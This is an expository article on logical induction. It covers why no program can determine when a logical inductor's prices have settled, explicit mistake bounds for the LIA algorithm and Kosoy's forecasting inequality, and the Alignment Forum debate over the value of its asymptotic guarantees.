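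The test also gives an answer for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. An independent sentence with a limiting probability of 0.9 gets a "yes", just as a theorem does, so a "yes" doesn't show that a sentence is provable. Because the test doesn't decide provability, the fact that no program can decide it is not enough to rule out a settling rule. The argument needs the stronger fact that no program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, even if it may give any answer for the others.

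### Why no program can separate the provable from the refutable

Two sets are recursively inseparable if no program that always finishes outputs "yes" on every member of one and "no" on every member of the other. ("Recursive" is an older word for "computable".) Alex asserts without proof that the provable and the refutable sentences are recursively inseparable. The standard proof is short and uses diagonalisation, which means building a program that does the opposite of whatever a supposed test predicts about it.

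The proof relies on one fact about Peano arithmetic. If a program finishes and outputs 1, the axioms prove that it outputs 1, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. The axioms also refute the claim that it outputs 0.

Suppose that a program S separates the two sets. Build another program D, which takes the text of any program p as its input and does the following:

1. Write down the sentence "p, run on its own text, outputs 0".
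2. Run S on that sentence.
3. If S answers "yes", output 1. If S answers "no", output 0.

When D runs on its own text, the sentence in step 1 becomes "D, run on its own text, outputs 0", which we call δ. If S answers "yes" on δ, then D outputs 1, so the axioms refute δ and S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", then D outputs 0, so the axioms prove δ and S should have answered "yes". S is wrong either way, so no program separates the two sets.

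In Alignment Forum comments on a related question, Mennen distinguishes two imaginary devices. A halting oracle determines whether any given program ever finishes, which is enough to decide what is provable. A consistent guessing oracle is weaker and only supplies truth values that don't contradict the axioms. A settling rule would provide a consistent guessing oracle, and the diagonal argument shows that no program can implement even this weaker device.

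### A sentence that defeats any given rule

Together, the two arguments show how to construct a counterexample to any proposed settling rule. If the test built from the rule replaces S in the program D, then D runs the rule on δ to get a day, computes the price of δ on that day, and makes δ false if the price is high and true if the price is low.

| Price of δ on the day the rule returns | Output of D | Status of δ | Limiting price of δ | Error on that day |
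|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 cents | 1 | Refutable | $0 | More than 50 cents |
| 50 cents or less | 0 | Provable | $1 | At least 50 cents |

For example, a cautious person might propose waiting until day 10^L for a sentence of L characters. If δ has 5,000 characters, its price on day 10^5000 is still at least 50 cents from its limit. Adding δ to a list of exceptions doesn't fix the rule, because it changes the rule's text, and with it the text of D, so the new rule fails on a new sentence. Every proposed rule must fail on infinitely many sentences. If one failed on only finitely many, a program could store a correct day for each of them and use the rule for the rest, and that program would be a settling rule.

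δ describes a computation that finishes, so the axioms either prove or disprove it. But part of that computation is working out the market's price for δ on the chosen day, so anyone who wants to settle δ by running D must first repeat all the work that went into that price.

A small extension of the recipe shows how late prices can settle. Let σ(L) be the first day by which the price of every sentence of at most L characters has settled to within 25 cents of its limit. Then σ eventually outgrows every computable function f. To prove this, we give D the extra input L and make it check the price on day f(L). The resulting sentence contains one fixed program and the digits of L, so for large L it has fewer than L characters. Its price on day f(L) is still at least 50 cents from its limit, so σ(L) > f(L).

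This result concerns the slowest sentence of each length, and most sentences might settle much earlier. Alex concludes that, "in the naive sense", nobody could even in principle run logical induction long enough to get probabilities they can trust. The proof supports this conclusion if it means that no single method of choosing a stopping day works for all sentences. Alex also expects that an efficient approximation could complete each day in a reasonable time but could never complete enough days to be accurate. The proof doesn't establish this for any particular sentence, because a function that no program can compute may still have small values on most inputs.

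### A limit on every computable market

The argument uses only three facts about the market: a program computes its prices, the price of every theorem converges to $1, and the price of every refutable sentence converges to $0. These facts also hold for the simple program that raises a sentence's price from $0 to $1 only when it finds a proof. So no algorithm can determine when that program's prices have settled either, even though the program is not a logical inductor.

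The criterion tolerates early errors, and a stricter one could exclude many markets with such errors, for example by limiting how much certain traders may win. But no stricter criterion can make a settling rule possible if it still requires a computable market whose prices become coherent in the limit.

### The same limit on timely learning

In the comment, Alex accepts that theorems in the 2016 paper give subtler reasons to take prices seriously before they approach their limits. But Alex objects that each of these theorems guarantees only that a pattern will eventually hold, in the same sense of "eventually" as in the convergence theorem. The comment doesn't prove anything further about them, but a short derivation extends the argument to provability induction.

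Suppose a program takes any efficiently computable list of sentences and always returns a day N with the following properties. If every sentence on the list is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n is above 75 cents from day N onwards. If every sentence is refutable, that price is below 25 cents from day N onwards. For any other list, N can be any number.

The list φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, and the price of its nth sentence on day n is the price of φ on day n. If φ is provable, its price on day N is above 75 cents, and if φ is refutable, it is below 25 cents. Checking the price on day N would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. No algorithm can do this, so the supposed program cannot exist.

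The derivation assumes that the program returns a day for every list. A weaker program might return a correct day for every list of theorems but could run forever on other lists. The separation argument doesn't cover this case, because someone who didn't know whether φ was provable might wait forever for the program to return a day.

For lists that repeat a single theorem φ, a program can compute a day after which the price stays within 30 cents of $1. Consider a trader that on day n runs the deductive process for n steps and buys one share of each sentence released so far that costs 70 cents or less. Its orders shrink to zero between 70 and 75 cents to keep them continuous. Every share it buys is certain to be worth $1, so it takes no risk and makes at least 30 cents on each full share. A logical inductor allows purchases of a full share only finitely many times, so there is a last day,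 M, on which one happens. A program that contains the number M can therefore run the deductive process until φ appears and return a day later than both that day and M.

This program is of little use, because it ignores everything the market learned before the proof arrived. The criterion also does not give M. No program can compute a bound on the wait for a proof from the sentence alone, because we could then search up to that bound and decide which sentences are provable. Andrew Critch, who developed the theory with Garrabrant and colleagues, draws a favourable conclusion from this. He writes in his seminar slides that learning can in principle outpace deduction "by an uncomputably large margin" on efficiently computable questions.

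For lists in general, even the modest program is impossible. A second derivation shows this, using the self-referential sentences that make continuous trading necessary. Let χₙ be the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. The market is computable, so either χₙ or "not χₙ" is a theorem. If χₙ is the theorem, it costs less than 50 cents on day n. If "not χₙ" is the theorem, χₙ costs at least 50 cents on day n. The two prices add up to about $1 for large n, so in this second case "not χₙ" costs at most 60 cents from some day K onwards. Therefore, for every n from K onwards, whichever of the two is a theorem costs at most 60 cents on day n.

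No single program can determine, for every program p, whether p ever finishes. For any given p, let two lists have "0=0" in every position, except that if p finishes after exactly t steps, position K + t contains χ in one list and "not χ" in the other, where χ is the self-referential sentence for day K + t. Both lists are efficiently computable, because filling in a position only requires running p for a limited number of steps.

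If p never finishes, both lists consist entirely of theorems, so the modest program returns a day for each. If p finishes after t steps, one of the lists still consists entirely of theorems, but the theorem in position K + t costs at most 60 cents on its own day. A correct bound for that list must be later than K + t. This gives a way to find out whether p finishes:

1. Run the modest program on both lists, and run p at the same time.
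2. If p finishes, the question is answered.
3. If the modest program returns a day for both lists first, take the later day and run p for that many steps.
4. If p still hasn't finished, it never will.

This procedure would decide the question for every p, so the modest program cannot exist. Narrower classes of lists may still have computable bounds. Any finite collection of lists has a computable bound for a given tolerance, because a program can store a day for each list. Neither derivation rules out a computable bound for an infinite class that excludes constructions like these.

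### Recognising the day when it comes

Although some program prints a correct settling day for any given sentence, because the day is a number that can be written into the program, no single program finds a correct day for every sentence. A reasoner might therefore try to recognise the day from the prices once it has arrived, instead of predicting it.

A test might declare a price settled once it has moved by less than a cent over the past million days. Every price converges, so every price eventually passes. Running the market until the price of φ passes therefore gives a day for any sentence φ. If the test were always right, this procedure would be a settling rule, so the test must sometimes be wrong. The recipe for δ produces an example, a sentence whose price holds steady for a million days while it is about 50 cents or more from its limit.

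Requiring the price to hold steady for a billion days, or from some day n until day 2ⁿ, doesn't help. Every convergent price eventually passes both tests, so each test declares some sentence's price settled before it is.

If a computable test never falsely declares a sentence settled, there are sentences that it never declares settled. One such test waits until the deductive process has proved or refuted the sentence. It also waits until after the last day on which the market badly misprices a sentence that the trader has already seen proved or refuted. This test eventually declares every provable and every refutable sentence settled, but it never declares an independent sentence settled, even though the price of that sentence also settles.

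### Computable in the limit

A quantity is computable in the limit if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever finishes, but an algorithm can compute the answer in the limit by guessing "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it finishes. This guess changes at most once and is right from some point on.

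The daily prices of a computable logical inductor are computable guesses that converge to its limiting prices, so the limiting prices are also computable in the limit. They are not computable in the ordinary sense, because a program that found the limiting price P∞(φ) to within 25 cents for every sentence φ would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

In the example of the running program, a "yes" is final and only a "no" might need to change. A logical inductor's price for an unproved sentence can rise or fall, so neither a high price nor a low one is final.

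Garrabrant and colleagues list computable approximation as the first requirement for a theory of logical uncertainty, and they point out that even this modest requirement excludes some proposals. For example, Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities in 2013, and Sawin and Demski showed in the same year that it has no computable approximation, meaning that no program's guesses converge to those probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues also observe that a reasoner can never finish refining its beliefs about logic, because it can always learn more logical facts by thinking for longer.

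A logical inductor that prices an unproved sentence at 97 cents is therefore offering to trade at that price today, but it has no general way to rule out a price of 3 cents on some later day. Similarly, someone who is 97% sure of Goldbach's conjecture can give reasons for that figure and bet on it, but without a proof or refutation they have no general way to find a date after which their confidence will no longer change.

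## What the published algorithm does bound

The criterion does not settle how logical inductors behave at finite times, but LIA is a specific market whose construction contains explicit numbers. These can be used to calculate an upper bound on how much a given trader can win from LIA. The bound limits how many mistakes of a given kind LIA can make, but not when it makes them. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this limit as a theorem, but it follows from their proofs in a few lines.

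LIA has three parts. A market maker finds prices at which a given trader gains almost nothing. A budgeter stops a trader before it loses more than a fixed sum. A trading firm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. Each day, LIA passes the firm's trading rule to the market maker, and the resulting prices are LIA's probabilities for that day.

### The market maker

A trader's rule for the day gives an order for every possible price list. The market maker receives this rule before setting prices, so it can search for prices at which the order is harmless.

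The search relies on an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at the current prices, then limits the result to between $0 and $1. For example, a trader might order 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means a sale. At 40 cents it orders 0.2 shares, so the adjustment raises the price to 60 cents. At 60 cents it orders nothing, and the price stays the same. If a trader instead orders one share at every price, the adjustment leaves only a price of $1 unchanged.

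A price list that the adjustment leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, since a purchase at any lower price would have pushed the price up. The trader gains nothing in any world, because a share bought for $1 or sold for $0 can't make a profit. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such a price list exists if the adjustment is continuous, which is why the construction requires traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices.

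An exact fixed point may contain irrational prices, which a program can't write out. The market maker therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. This tolerance is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10. The tolerances for any finite number of days add up to less than $1, so a trader that faces the market maker alone can never be $1 ahead.

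The market maker checks every assignment of truth values, including absurd ones, and does not use the deductive process, so it uses no mathematical knowledge. If the only trader always bought "1+1=3", the market maker would price that sentence at $1. LIA's learning about mathematics must come from the competition between traders and from the budgeter, which removes traders that lose.

### The budgeter

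The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day, it computes how much money the trader has left in each plausible world, which is b plus the trader's net worth in that world. If the day's order would lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, the budgeter shrinks the whole order until no plausible world has such a loss.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 is $7 behind in its worst plausible world and places an order that would lose another $6 there. It has $3 left in that world, so the budgeter halves the order. The full order would have put the trader $13 behind, so the budgeter cancels all its orders from the next day on. It does this to any trader whose original orders would have lost its entire budget or more in a world that was plausible at the time. A trader therefore has at most one order shrunk before it is stopped for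 good.

The stop is permanent even if the deductive process rules out the bad world a day later. In the earlier example, a trader buys a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, the market never moves the price, and the proof arrives on day 100. The trader's possible loss peaks at $49.50. With a budget of $50, it keeps buying and its profit grows forever. With a budget of $49, it reaches its limit on day 98 and buys nothing more. Its 98 shares pay $98 on day 100, for a profit of $49 that never grows.

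Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the budgeter keeps the value of a trader's holdings from falling below −b in any plausible world, and that it doesn't change a trader whose holdings would have stayed above −b anyway. So if a trader exploits a market, its budgeted version also exploits that market with a large enough whole-number budget.

### The trading firm

The firm works from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, along with many programs that never produce a valid order. Garrabrant and colleagues build this list by enumerating all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the firm runs the kth program for as many steps as the kth polynomial allows. If the program finishes in time with a valid trading rule, the firm uses that rule. Otherwise, trader k orders nothing that day.

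Nobody can tell in general how large a budget a trader needs, so the firm runs a separate copy of each trader with every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b of trader k by a weight of

2^(−k−b),

and adds them all up. Trader k joins only on day k, so just n traders can be active on day n. Each still has infinitely many copies, but on any given day all copies with large enough budgets place the same order, and the firm can add their weights in one step.

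The weights ensure that all the copies together can lose the firm at most $2. A copy with budget b at place k on the list can lose at most b dollars, which costs the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting. The budgets contribute a factor of 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2, and the places on the list contribute a factor of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The $2 bound is the product of these two sums.

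A small example shows how this arrangement produces knowledge. Suppose the deductive process has released a sentence φ on day 1, and only two traders deal in it. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.1 − p. Their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the orders cancel at a price of about 63 cents (ignoring the market maker's tolerance). Trader 2 is then selling a proved theorem for 63 cents, and each of its copies loses about 20 cents a day in every plausible world. The copy with a budget of $1 runs out of money on its sixth day of trading, which halves trader 2's weight and raises the price to 74 cents. The price rises to 81 cents when the copy with a budget of $2 runs out, to 85 cents after the next, and so on towards 90. It can rise above 90 cents only if the firm includes a trader that buys at higher prices.

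The example also shows that a trader late on the list has little influence. If the trader aiming for 10 cents were at place 21 instead of place 2, its weight would be about a millionth of trader 1's, and the price would stay within a ten-thousandth of a cent of 90 cents from the start. The trader at place 21 would have just as little influence if it were right and trader 1 were mistaken. It would have to wait for trader 1's copies to run out of money, or win enough to place much larger orders.

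### The most a trader can win

LIA's prices are the market maker's answer to the firm, so the firm gains less than $1 in total. Suppose that trader k, counting only its trades from day k on, never falls to −b in any plausible world. The budgeter then leaves its copy with budget b untouched. If this copy has gained G dollars, it has brought the firm G × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and all the other copies can have lost at most $2. Therefore

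G × 2^(−k−b) − 2 < 1, so G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For the trader at place 20 with a budget of $1, the bound is 3 × 2²¹, or about $6.3 million. The 3 is the sum of the market maker's tolerances, which is $1, and the most the firm can lose on its copies, which is $2. The factor 2^(k+b) is the inverse of the copy's weight. The firm invests about a twenty-thousandth of a cent in this copy, so the copy has to win millions of dollars at its own scale to bring the firm $3.

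The bound can be halved. If budget b never restricts the trader, no larger budget does either, so the copies with budgets of b or more all make the same gains. Their combined weight is twice that of the copy with budget b, so G < 3 × 2^(k+b−1). The table shows both bounds for a trader with a budget of $1.

| Place on the list | First day of trading | Simple bound on gains | Sharper bound on gains | Profitable trades of at least 10 cents (sharper bound) |
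|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $12 | $6 | fewer than 60 |
| 10 | 10 | $6,144 | $3,072 | fewer than 30,720 |
| 20 | 20 | $6,291,456 | $3,145,728 | fewer than 31,457,280 |
| 40 | 40 | $6.6 × 10¹² | $3.3 × 10¹² | fewer than 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 100 | $7.6 × 10³⁰ | $3.8 × 10³⁰ | fewer than 3.8 × 10³¹ |

A bound on a trader's profit also limits how many pricing mistakes LIA can make. Suppose a trader deals only in the theorem "1+1=2". It waits until the deductive process has released the theorem, then buys one share on every day when the price is 90 cents or less. (Its orders shrink to zero between 90 and 95 cents to keep the strategy continuous.) Each full share earns a certain profit of at least 10 cents, so the trader takes no risk and a budget of $1 is enough. If the trader is at place 20 in LIA's list, LIA can price the released theorem at 90 cents or less on at most about 63 million days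 by the simple bound, or about 31 million by the sharper one. It may do so on far fewer days, or never.

Traders can't all reach their bounds, because in any plausible world the gains of all the copies that are ahead, each multiplied by its weight, add up to less than $3. If the copies of one trader come close to their bound, the gains of all the others must stay correspondingly small.

The bound doesn't cover anything that happens before day k. A trader's budget b may also need to be larger than its own trades would require. A trader that bought a share on day 5 takes no new risk by selling it on day 50. But if the firm admits the trader only on day 20, the firm's copy sells a share it never bought and can lose money on it. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for a finite difference between the trader and the firm's copy, which may require a larger b.

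### A number of mistakes without dates

For a proved theorem, a program can compute an upper bound on the number of mistakes from the trader's place on the list. This is compatible with the results on settling days because the bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. They may come on 31 million consecutive days or with enormous gaps in between. If LIA priced the theorem at 90 cents only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the bound would still allow a mistake on a day whose number has more than 31 million digits.

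LIA makes at most 31,457,279 mistakes on "1+1=2". If it has made only five so far, this bound doesn't rule out more, even if the last was a billion days ago.

For theorems that the market has to price before they are proved, the bound is weaker still, because a trader can't buy on every day when the price is wrong without running up a large possible loss. In the earlier example of theorems that always cost 90 cents, the patient trader makes its sixth purchase on day 2^65536. The price is wrong every day until then, but only the trader's five profitable trades count towards the bound.

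The limit on mistakes is lower when proofs arrive sooner. Suppose each theorem's proof arrives exactly ten days after the day its price matters. A trader can then buy a tenth of a share in each theorem priced at 90 cents or less on that day. It never holds more than one unsettled share in total, so a budget of $1 lets it act on every such mistake, and it earns at least a cent each time. At place 20, this trader limits LIA to fewer than 315 million mistakes of 10 cents or more over the whole infinite list of theorems (from day 20 on). With a delay of 1,000 days, the same argument gives a limit a hundred times larger, and with delays that grow without bound, it gives no limit on the total.

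### Kosoy's inequality

The same reasoning works outside logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the construction, calling the market a forecaster and the traders gamblers. The forecaster observes an endless sequence of events and assigns probabilities to everything that may follow. A gambler's bet pays its actual value minus the value the forecaster expects, so every bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities. For example, if the forecaster gives a pattern of events a 30% probability, a bet on it gains 70 cents if the pattern occurs and loses 30 cents if it doesn't.

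Kosoy aims to predict environments that are too complex to model fully but have some simple regularity. In one example, every second observation repeats the one before it, while the rest can be anything. A gambler that bets on the repetitions profits as long as the forecaster fails to expect them. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of gamblers, some forecaster prevents every gambler on the list from making infinite profits on a finite budget. The proof does not cover how much computation the forecaster needs.

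In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, Kosoy added an explicit bound. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k and ζ(c) the weight of budget c, with each set of weights adding up to 1. There is a forecaster such that if gambler k's possible losses have stayed below b, its possible gains so far are at most

(the sum of c × ζ(c) over all budgets c) ÷ (ξ(k) × the sum of ζ(c) over all budgets c > b).

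The bound is the average budget divided by the total weight of the copies of gambler k whose budgets are larger than b. With LIA's weights, the average budget is 2, and the bound for k = 20 and b = 1 is 2 ÷ (2⁻²⁰ × 1/2), or about $4.2 million.

This figure lies between the two bounds for LIA because of two small differences. Kosoy's forecaster uses an exact fixed point, so the gamblers together gain nothing and the numerator is 2 instead of 3. But Kosoy's denominator leaves out the copy whose budget is exactly b. Including that copy, as the sharper bound for LIA does, would reduce the figure to $2.1 million.

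Kosoy describes the inequality as a bound on something like the number of mistakes, not on the convergence time, and compares it to the standard guarantees of online learning, the study of step-by-step prediction.

The weights in the inequality can be chosen freely, and LIA's bound is so large partly because its weights were chosen for convenience. Suppose gambler k gets a weight of 1 ÷ (k × (k + 1)) instead of 2⁻ᵏ. These weights also add up to 1 but shrink much more slowly. For k = 20 and b = 1, the bound falls from $4.2 million to $1,680. The bound rises for gamblers 2 to 4, for example from $16 to $24 at k = 2.

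A similar change reduces how fast the bound grows with a trader's budget. With LIA's weights, every extra dollar of budget doubles the bound, so the bound for a trader that has to risk $50 is 2⁴⁹ times the bound for one that risks $1. If ζ(c) is instead proportional to 1 ÷ (c × (c + 1) × (c + 2)), the bound becomes (b + 1)(b + 2) ÷ ξ(k), and going from $1 to $50 multiplies it by only 442. Similar weights would also work in LIA, because its proof requires only that a program can add up the weights and that the firm's total risk is finite.

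### The order of the list

A trader's place on the list determines both its first day and its bound. The 2016 paper doesn't fix the order, and any computable enumeration works, so someone could fill the first trillion places with programs that never trade.

Even a natural order puts most interesting traders very far down the list. If the list orders programs by length, a program of L bits may be near place 2ᴸ, because there are 2ᴸ strings of L bits. Its bound is then about 2^(2ᴸ). A program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, may be near place 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

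IAFF User 240, the critic whose essay prompted the Alignment Forum discussion, draws attention to the traders that enter the firm's sum late. On any given day, all but finitely many traders have yet to enter, so they have no effect on the prices. Someone who knows only that LIA will eventually withstand a certain trader can't tell whether that trader has entered yet.

Kosoy replied that the delay isn't essential in the forecasting version. That version only needs gamblers whose bets are limited in size, so an infinite sum can include all of them from the first day. But admitting a trader early has little effect by itself if its weight is 2^(−2^100).

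Weighting traders by program length would help more. In the discussion, Kosoy suggested writing each trader as a program with a time limit and giving it a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. If no program in the chosen language is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, and the bound can be derived as before with L in place of k. The firm could also admit all programs of up to n bits on day n, so that a program of L bits joins on day L. The table compares the two arrangements for a trader with a budget of $1, using the sharper bound.

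| Program length in bits | First day, listed by length | Bound, listed by length | First day, weighted by length | Bound, weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 32 | about $1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 5 | $96 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | about $5 × 10³⁰⁸ | 10 | $3,072 |
| 20 | about 1 million | a number of about 316,000 digits | 20 | $3.1 million |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | a number of about 4 × 10²⁹ digits | 100 | $3.8 × 10³⁰ |

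The bounds in the last column still double with every added bit. For a program of realistic size, such as 1,000 bits, the bound is around 10³⁰¹ dollars, which is too large to offer practical protection. The weights do, however, make the bound smaller for traders that detect simple patterns than for those that detect complicated ones.

Program length also depends on the programming language. A trader that takes 50 bits in one language may take 500 in another. For predictors without time limits, the choice of language is known to make only a limited difference. Kosoy did not know whether different languages would produce similar logical inductors, and noted that time limits complicate the question because translating a program can change how long it runs.

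### Runtime and rates of convergence

In a short section on speed in the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they chose their definitions to make the results clear rather than the algorithm efficient. LIA has no definite running time, because its speed depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker lists fractions.

The brute-force search can take a huge amount of computation even in a small case. If the firm deals in only ten sentences and the market maker considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰ possible price lists, and the market maker may have to test each against 1,024 assignments of truth values. The tolerance halves every day, so later searches may need much finer prices, and the number of sentences grows as more traders join.

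Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors in general to face a trade-off between the time it takes to compute the prices for day n and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they leave its size as an open problem. They do prove that, for every implementation, no program can compute a day for each sentence φ and tolerance ε such that, if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε after that day. This holds even if the program may return any day when φ isn't a theorem.

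The proof runs two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a tolerance ε and a day, later than the day the rule gives for ε, on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough tolerance. One of the two always finishes, so the rule would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

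This rule has to be right only about theorems, which makes it less demanding than a settling rule in that respect, but it has to work for every tolerance. A rule that worked only for a tolerance of 25 cents would not be enough for this proof, because an unprovable sentence whose limiting price is 90 cents might never trigger the second search.

The mistake bound is consistent with this result. For the trader that buys "1+1=2", a program can compute, for every tolerance, a limit on the number of mistakes LIA makes after the proof. To compute a date by which the mistakes end, the program would also need a limit on how long LIA can go between mistakes.

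### Counting in different days

A limit on the number of mistakes is better than a date in that it doesn't depend on how the days are numbered. Keeping only days 2^(2ⁿ) of a logical inductor, and thinning the deductive process in the same way, produces a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. The same kind of proof works for other classes of traders and other gaps between days. For example, keeping only days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on protects the market against traders that may take 2ⁿ steps on day n, or any fixed power of 2ⁿ.

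This renumbering changes the day on which a trader starts. In LIA's own numbering, the trader at place 2¹⁰⁰ on LIA's list starts trading on day 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In the market that keeps only the powers of two, it starts on day 100. In the market that keeps only days 2^(2ⁿ), it has not started by day 6, which is LIA's day 2⁶⁴, but it has by day 7, which is LIA's day 2¹²⁸. The prices on the remaining days are the same in all three markets, and thinning can only remove mistakes, so LIA's limit on the number of mistakes still holds.

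The new numbering saves no computation. Day 7 of the most thinned market is day 2¹²⁸ of LIA, and computing its prices by LIA's procedure requires first working through more than 10³⁸ earlier days. The market converges in fewer days only because each day contains more work, which illustrates the trade-off that Garrabrant and colleagues describe.

A market can also withstand stronger traders without skipping any days if the firm's list includes them from the start. The Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* uses this method to build two logical inductors for Peano arithmetic that disagree forever. Market A can be any logical inductor, and the nth sentence says that its own price in market A on day n is below 50 cents. Market A can't determine on day n whether the nth sentence is true, and its price for the sentence that day tends to 50 cents as n grows.

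Market B has the same three parts as LIA, but its traders have enough time to compute market A's prices. These traders can work out on day n whether the nth sentence is true, so market B's price for it on that day approaches $0 or $1. For all large n, the two markets therefore differ by nearly 50 cents on the nth sentence on day n. Market B's list of traders also contains all the polynomial-time traders, so it satisfies the original criterion.

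The average of their prices doesn't satisfy the criterion. The average is close to 75 cents when the nth sentence is true and close to 25 cents when that sentence is false, so a trader that buys near 75 cents and sells near 25 gains about 25 cents each time. The trader can exploit the averaged market by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading again.

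## The dispute over whether such guarantees are worth having

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logical facts when a reasoner can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. They don't recommend running LIA, and they concede that its convergence bounds are poor. *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)".

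Short descriptions of the result can sound stronger than this. The announcement describes an algorithm that "outpaces deduction". *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction to the theory from the same month, says that the algorithm "eventually outpaces" the deductive process. The dispute is largely about how much the qualifier "eventually" reduces the value of the guarantee.

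The dispute began with a Tumblr essay by IAFF User 240, who gives his name as Rob, and continued in the comments on *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, the Alignment Forum post that linked to the essay.

### What the criterion leaves out

IAFF User 240 accepts the theorems but considers the definition of exploitation too weak to pick out reasoners that perform well at finite times. The definition does not depend on how quickly the market corrects the error that a trader profits from, so a market counts as unexploited whether the correction comes after three days or after 10¹⁰⁰ days.

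The missing information matters most when someone asks about many errors at once. Suppose that 1,000 traders each profit from a different kind of error, and that the market eventually reduces each kind to less than a cent. By the latest of those 1,000 correction days, it has reduced them all. With infinitely many traders there may be no such day, because the correction times may grow without limit. Even if we know that the market is a logical inductor, we can't tell whether by day one million it has corrected most of the errors that anyone cares about or none of them. This is what the critic means by calling the guarantees pointwise.

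His essay also compared LIA to an "author-bot" that generates every string of characters in some arbitrary order. The bot would eventually produce every great novel, but this wouldn't make it a good novelist. Kosoy replied that the comparison overlooks the order of the traders, since a sensible version of the algorithm would favour simple traders, which are likely to be more useful than complicated ones. The reply is fair for a version of LIA built that way, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require a preference for simple traders.

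### Newton's method and a list of fractions

The critic's main example compares two ways of finding a root of a function, a point where the function equals zero. Newton's method starts with a guess and uses the function's slope to improve it. The other method lists all the fractions in an arbitrary order and tries one at each step. Both converge under suitable conditions, the second because there are fractions as close to the root as anyone could want.

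For example, the positive root of x² − 2 is the square root of 2, about 1.41421356. Each step of Newton's method replaces the guess x with the average of x and 2/x. The table compares this method, starting from a guess of 1, with a search through a list of positive fractions whose first trillion entries all happen to be above 100. The search keeps the closest fraction found so far.

| Step | Newton's estimate | Error of Newton's estimate | Error of the best fraction so far |
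|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.086 | more than 98 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | 0.0025 | more than 98 |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 0.000002 | more than 98 |
| 4 | 1.414213562375 | 0.000000000002 | more than 98 |
| 1 trillion | – | – | more than 98 |

The critic thinks the list of fractions meets the technical definition of convergence "but not the intuitions behind" it. He thinks LIA is similar, since it also works through an infinite list in an arbitrary order and its guarantees come from reaching every item eventually.

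Kosoy pointed out two differences. A list of all the fractions trivially comes arbitrarily close to the root, whereas it is far from trivial that a computable market can satisfy the criterion. Kosoy also considers the list contrived in a way that the forecaster's construction is not, but concedes that this judgement is subjective.

Kosoy is clearly right about the difficulty of the proof. But a property can be hard to achieve and still be of little use, so the difficulty doesn't answer the objection.

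The comparison is also inexact in ways that neither of them mentions. The list of fractions has a computable convergence bound. A program can calculate the square root of 2 to any accuracy, search the list for a fraction close enough to it, and report the step at which that fraction appears. No program can do the equivalent for a logical inductor's prices on every sentence. LIA is worse in this respect, but unlike the list, it shifts influence from losing traders to winning ones, which is where the bound on its mistakes comes from.

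### An algorithm that stops admitting traders

The critic's other example alters LIA so that it stops admitting new traders after number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The criterion covers all efficiently computable traders, so the change invalidates the proof that the market satisfies it, along with the proof of every theorem that depends on the criterion. But trader k joins LIA only on day k, so the altered program and the original produce exactly the same prices until day 3↑↑↑3. The critic writes in *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* that the change "will not change any of the output I'll see in my lifetime".

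Kosoy replied that the alteration does less damage than this suggests. The altered program still can't lose without limit to any trader it admits. Provability induction, for example, needs only one trader for each tolerance and each list of theorems. If the program admits the trader for a one-cent tolerance on a certain list, the prices on that list still end up within a cent of $1.

The critic answered that the theorems in the 2016 paper cover infinitely many lists and tolerances, but the guarantees would still hold for only finitely many of them. Someone would have to go back to the proofs to learn which ones, because the published theorems no longer apply.

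Both of them are right. The bound on a trader's winnings also still holds after the alteration, for every trader that the program includes, because removing other traders can't increase the trading firm's possible losses. So the altered program keeps the one kind of guarantee that puts an explicit numerical limit on LIA's mistakes, but it no longer guarantees that every efficient trader will eventually be included.

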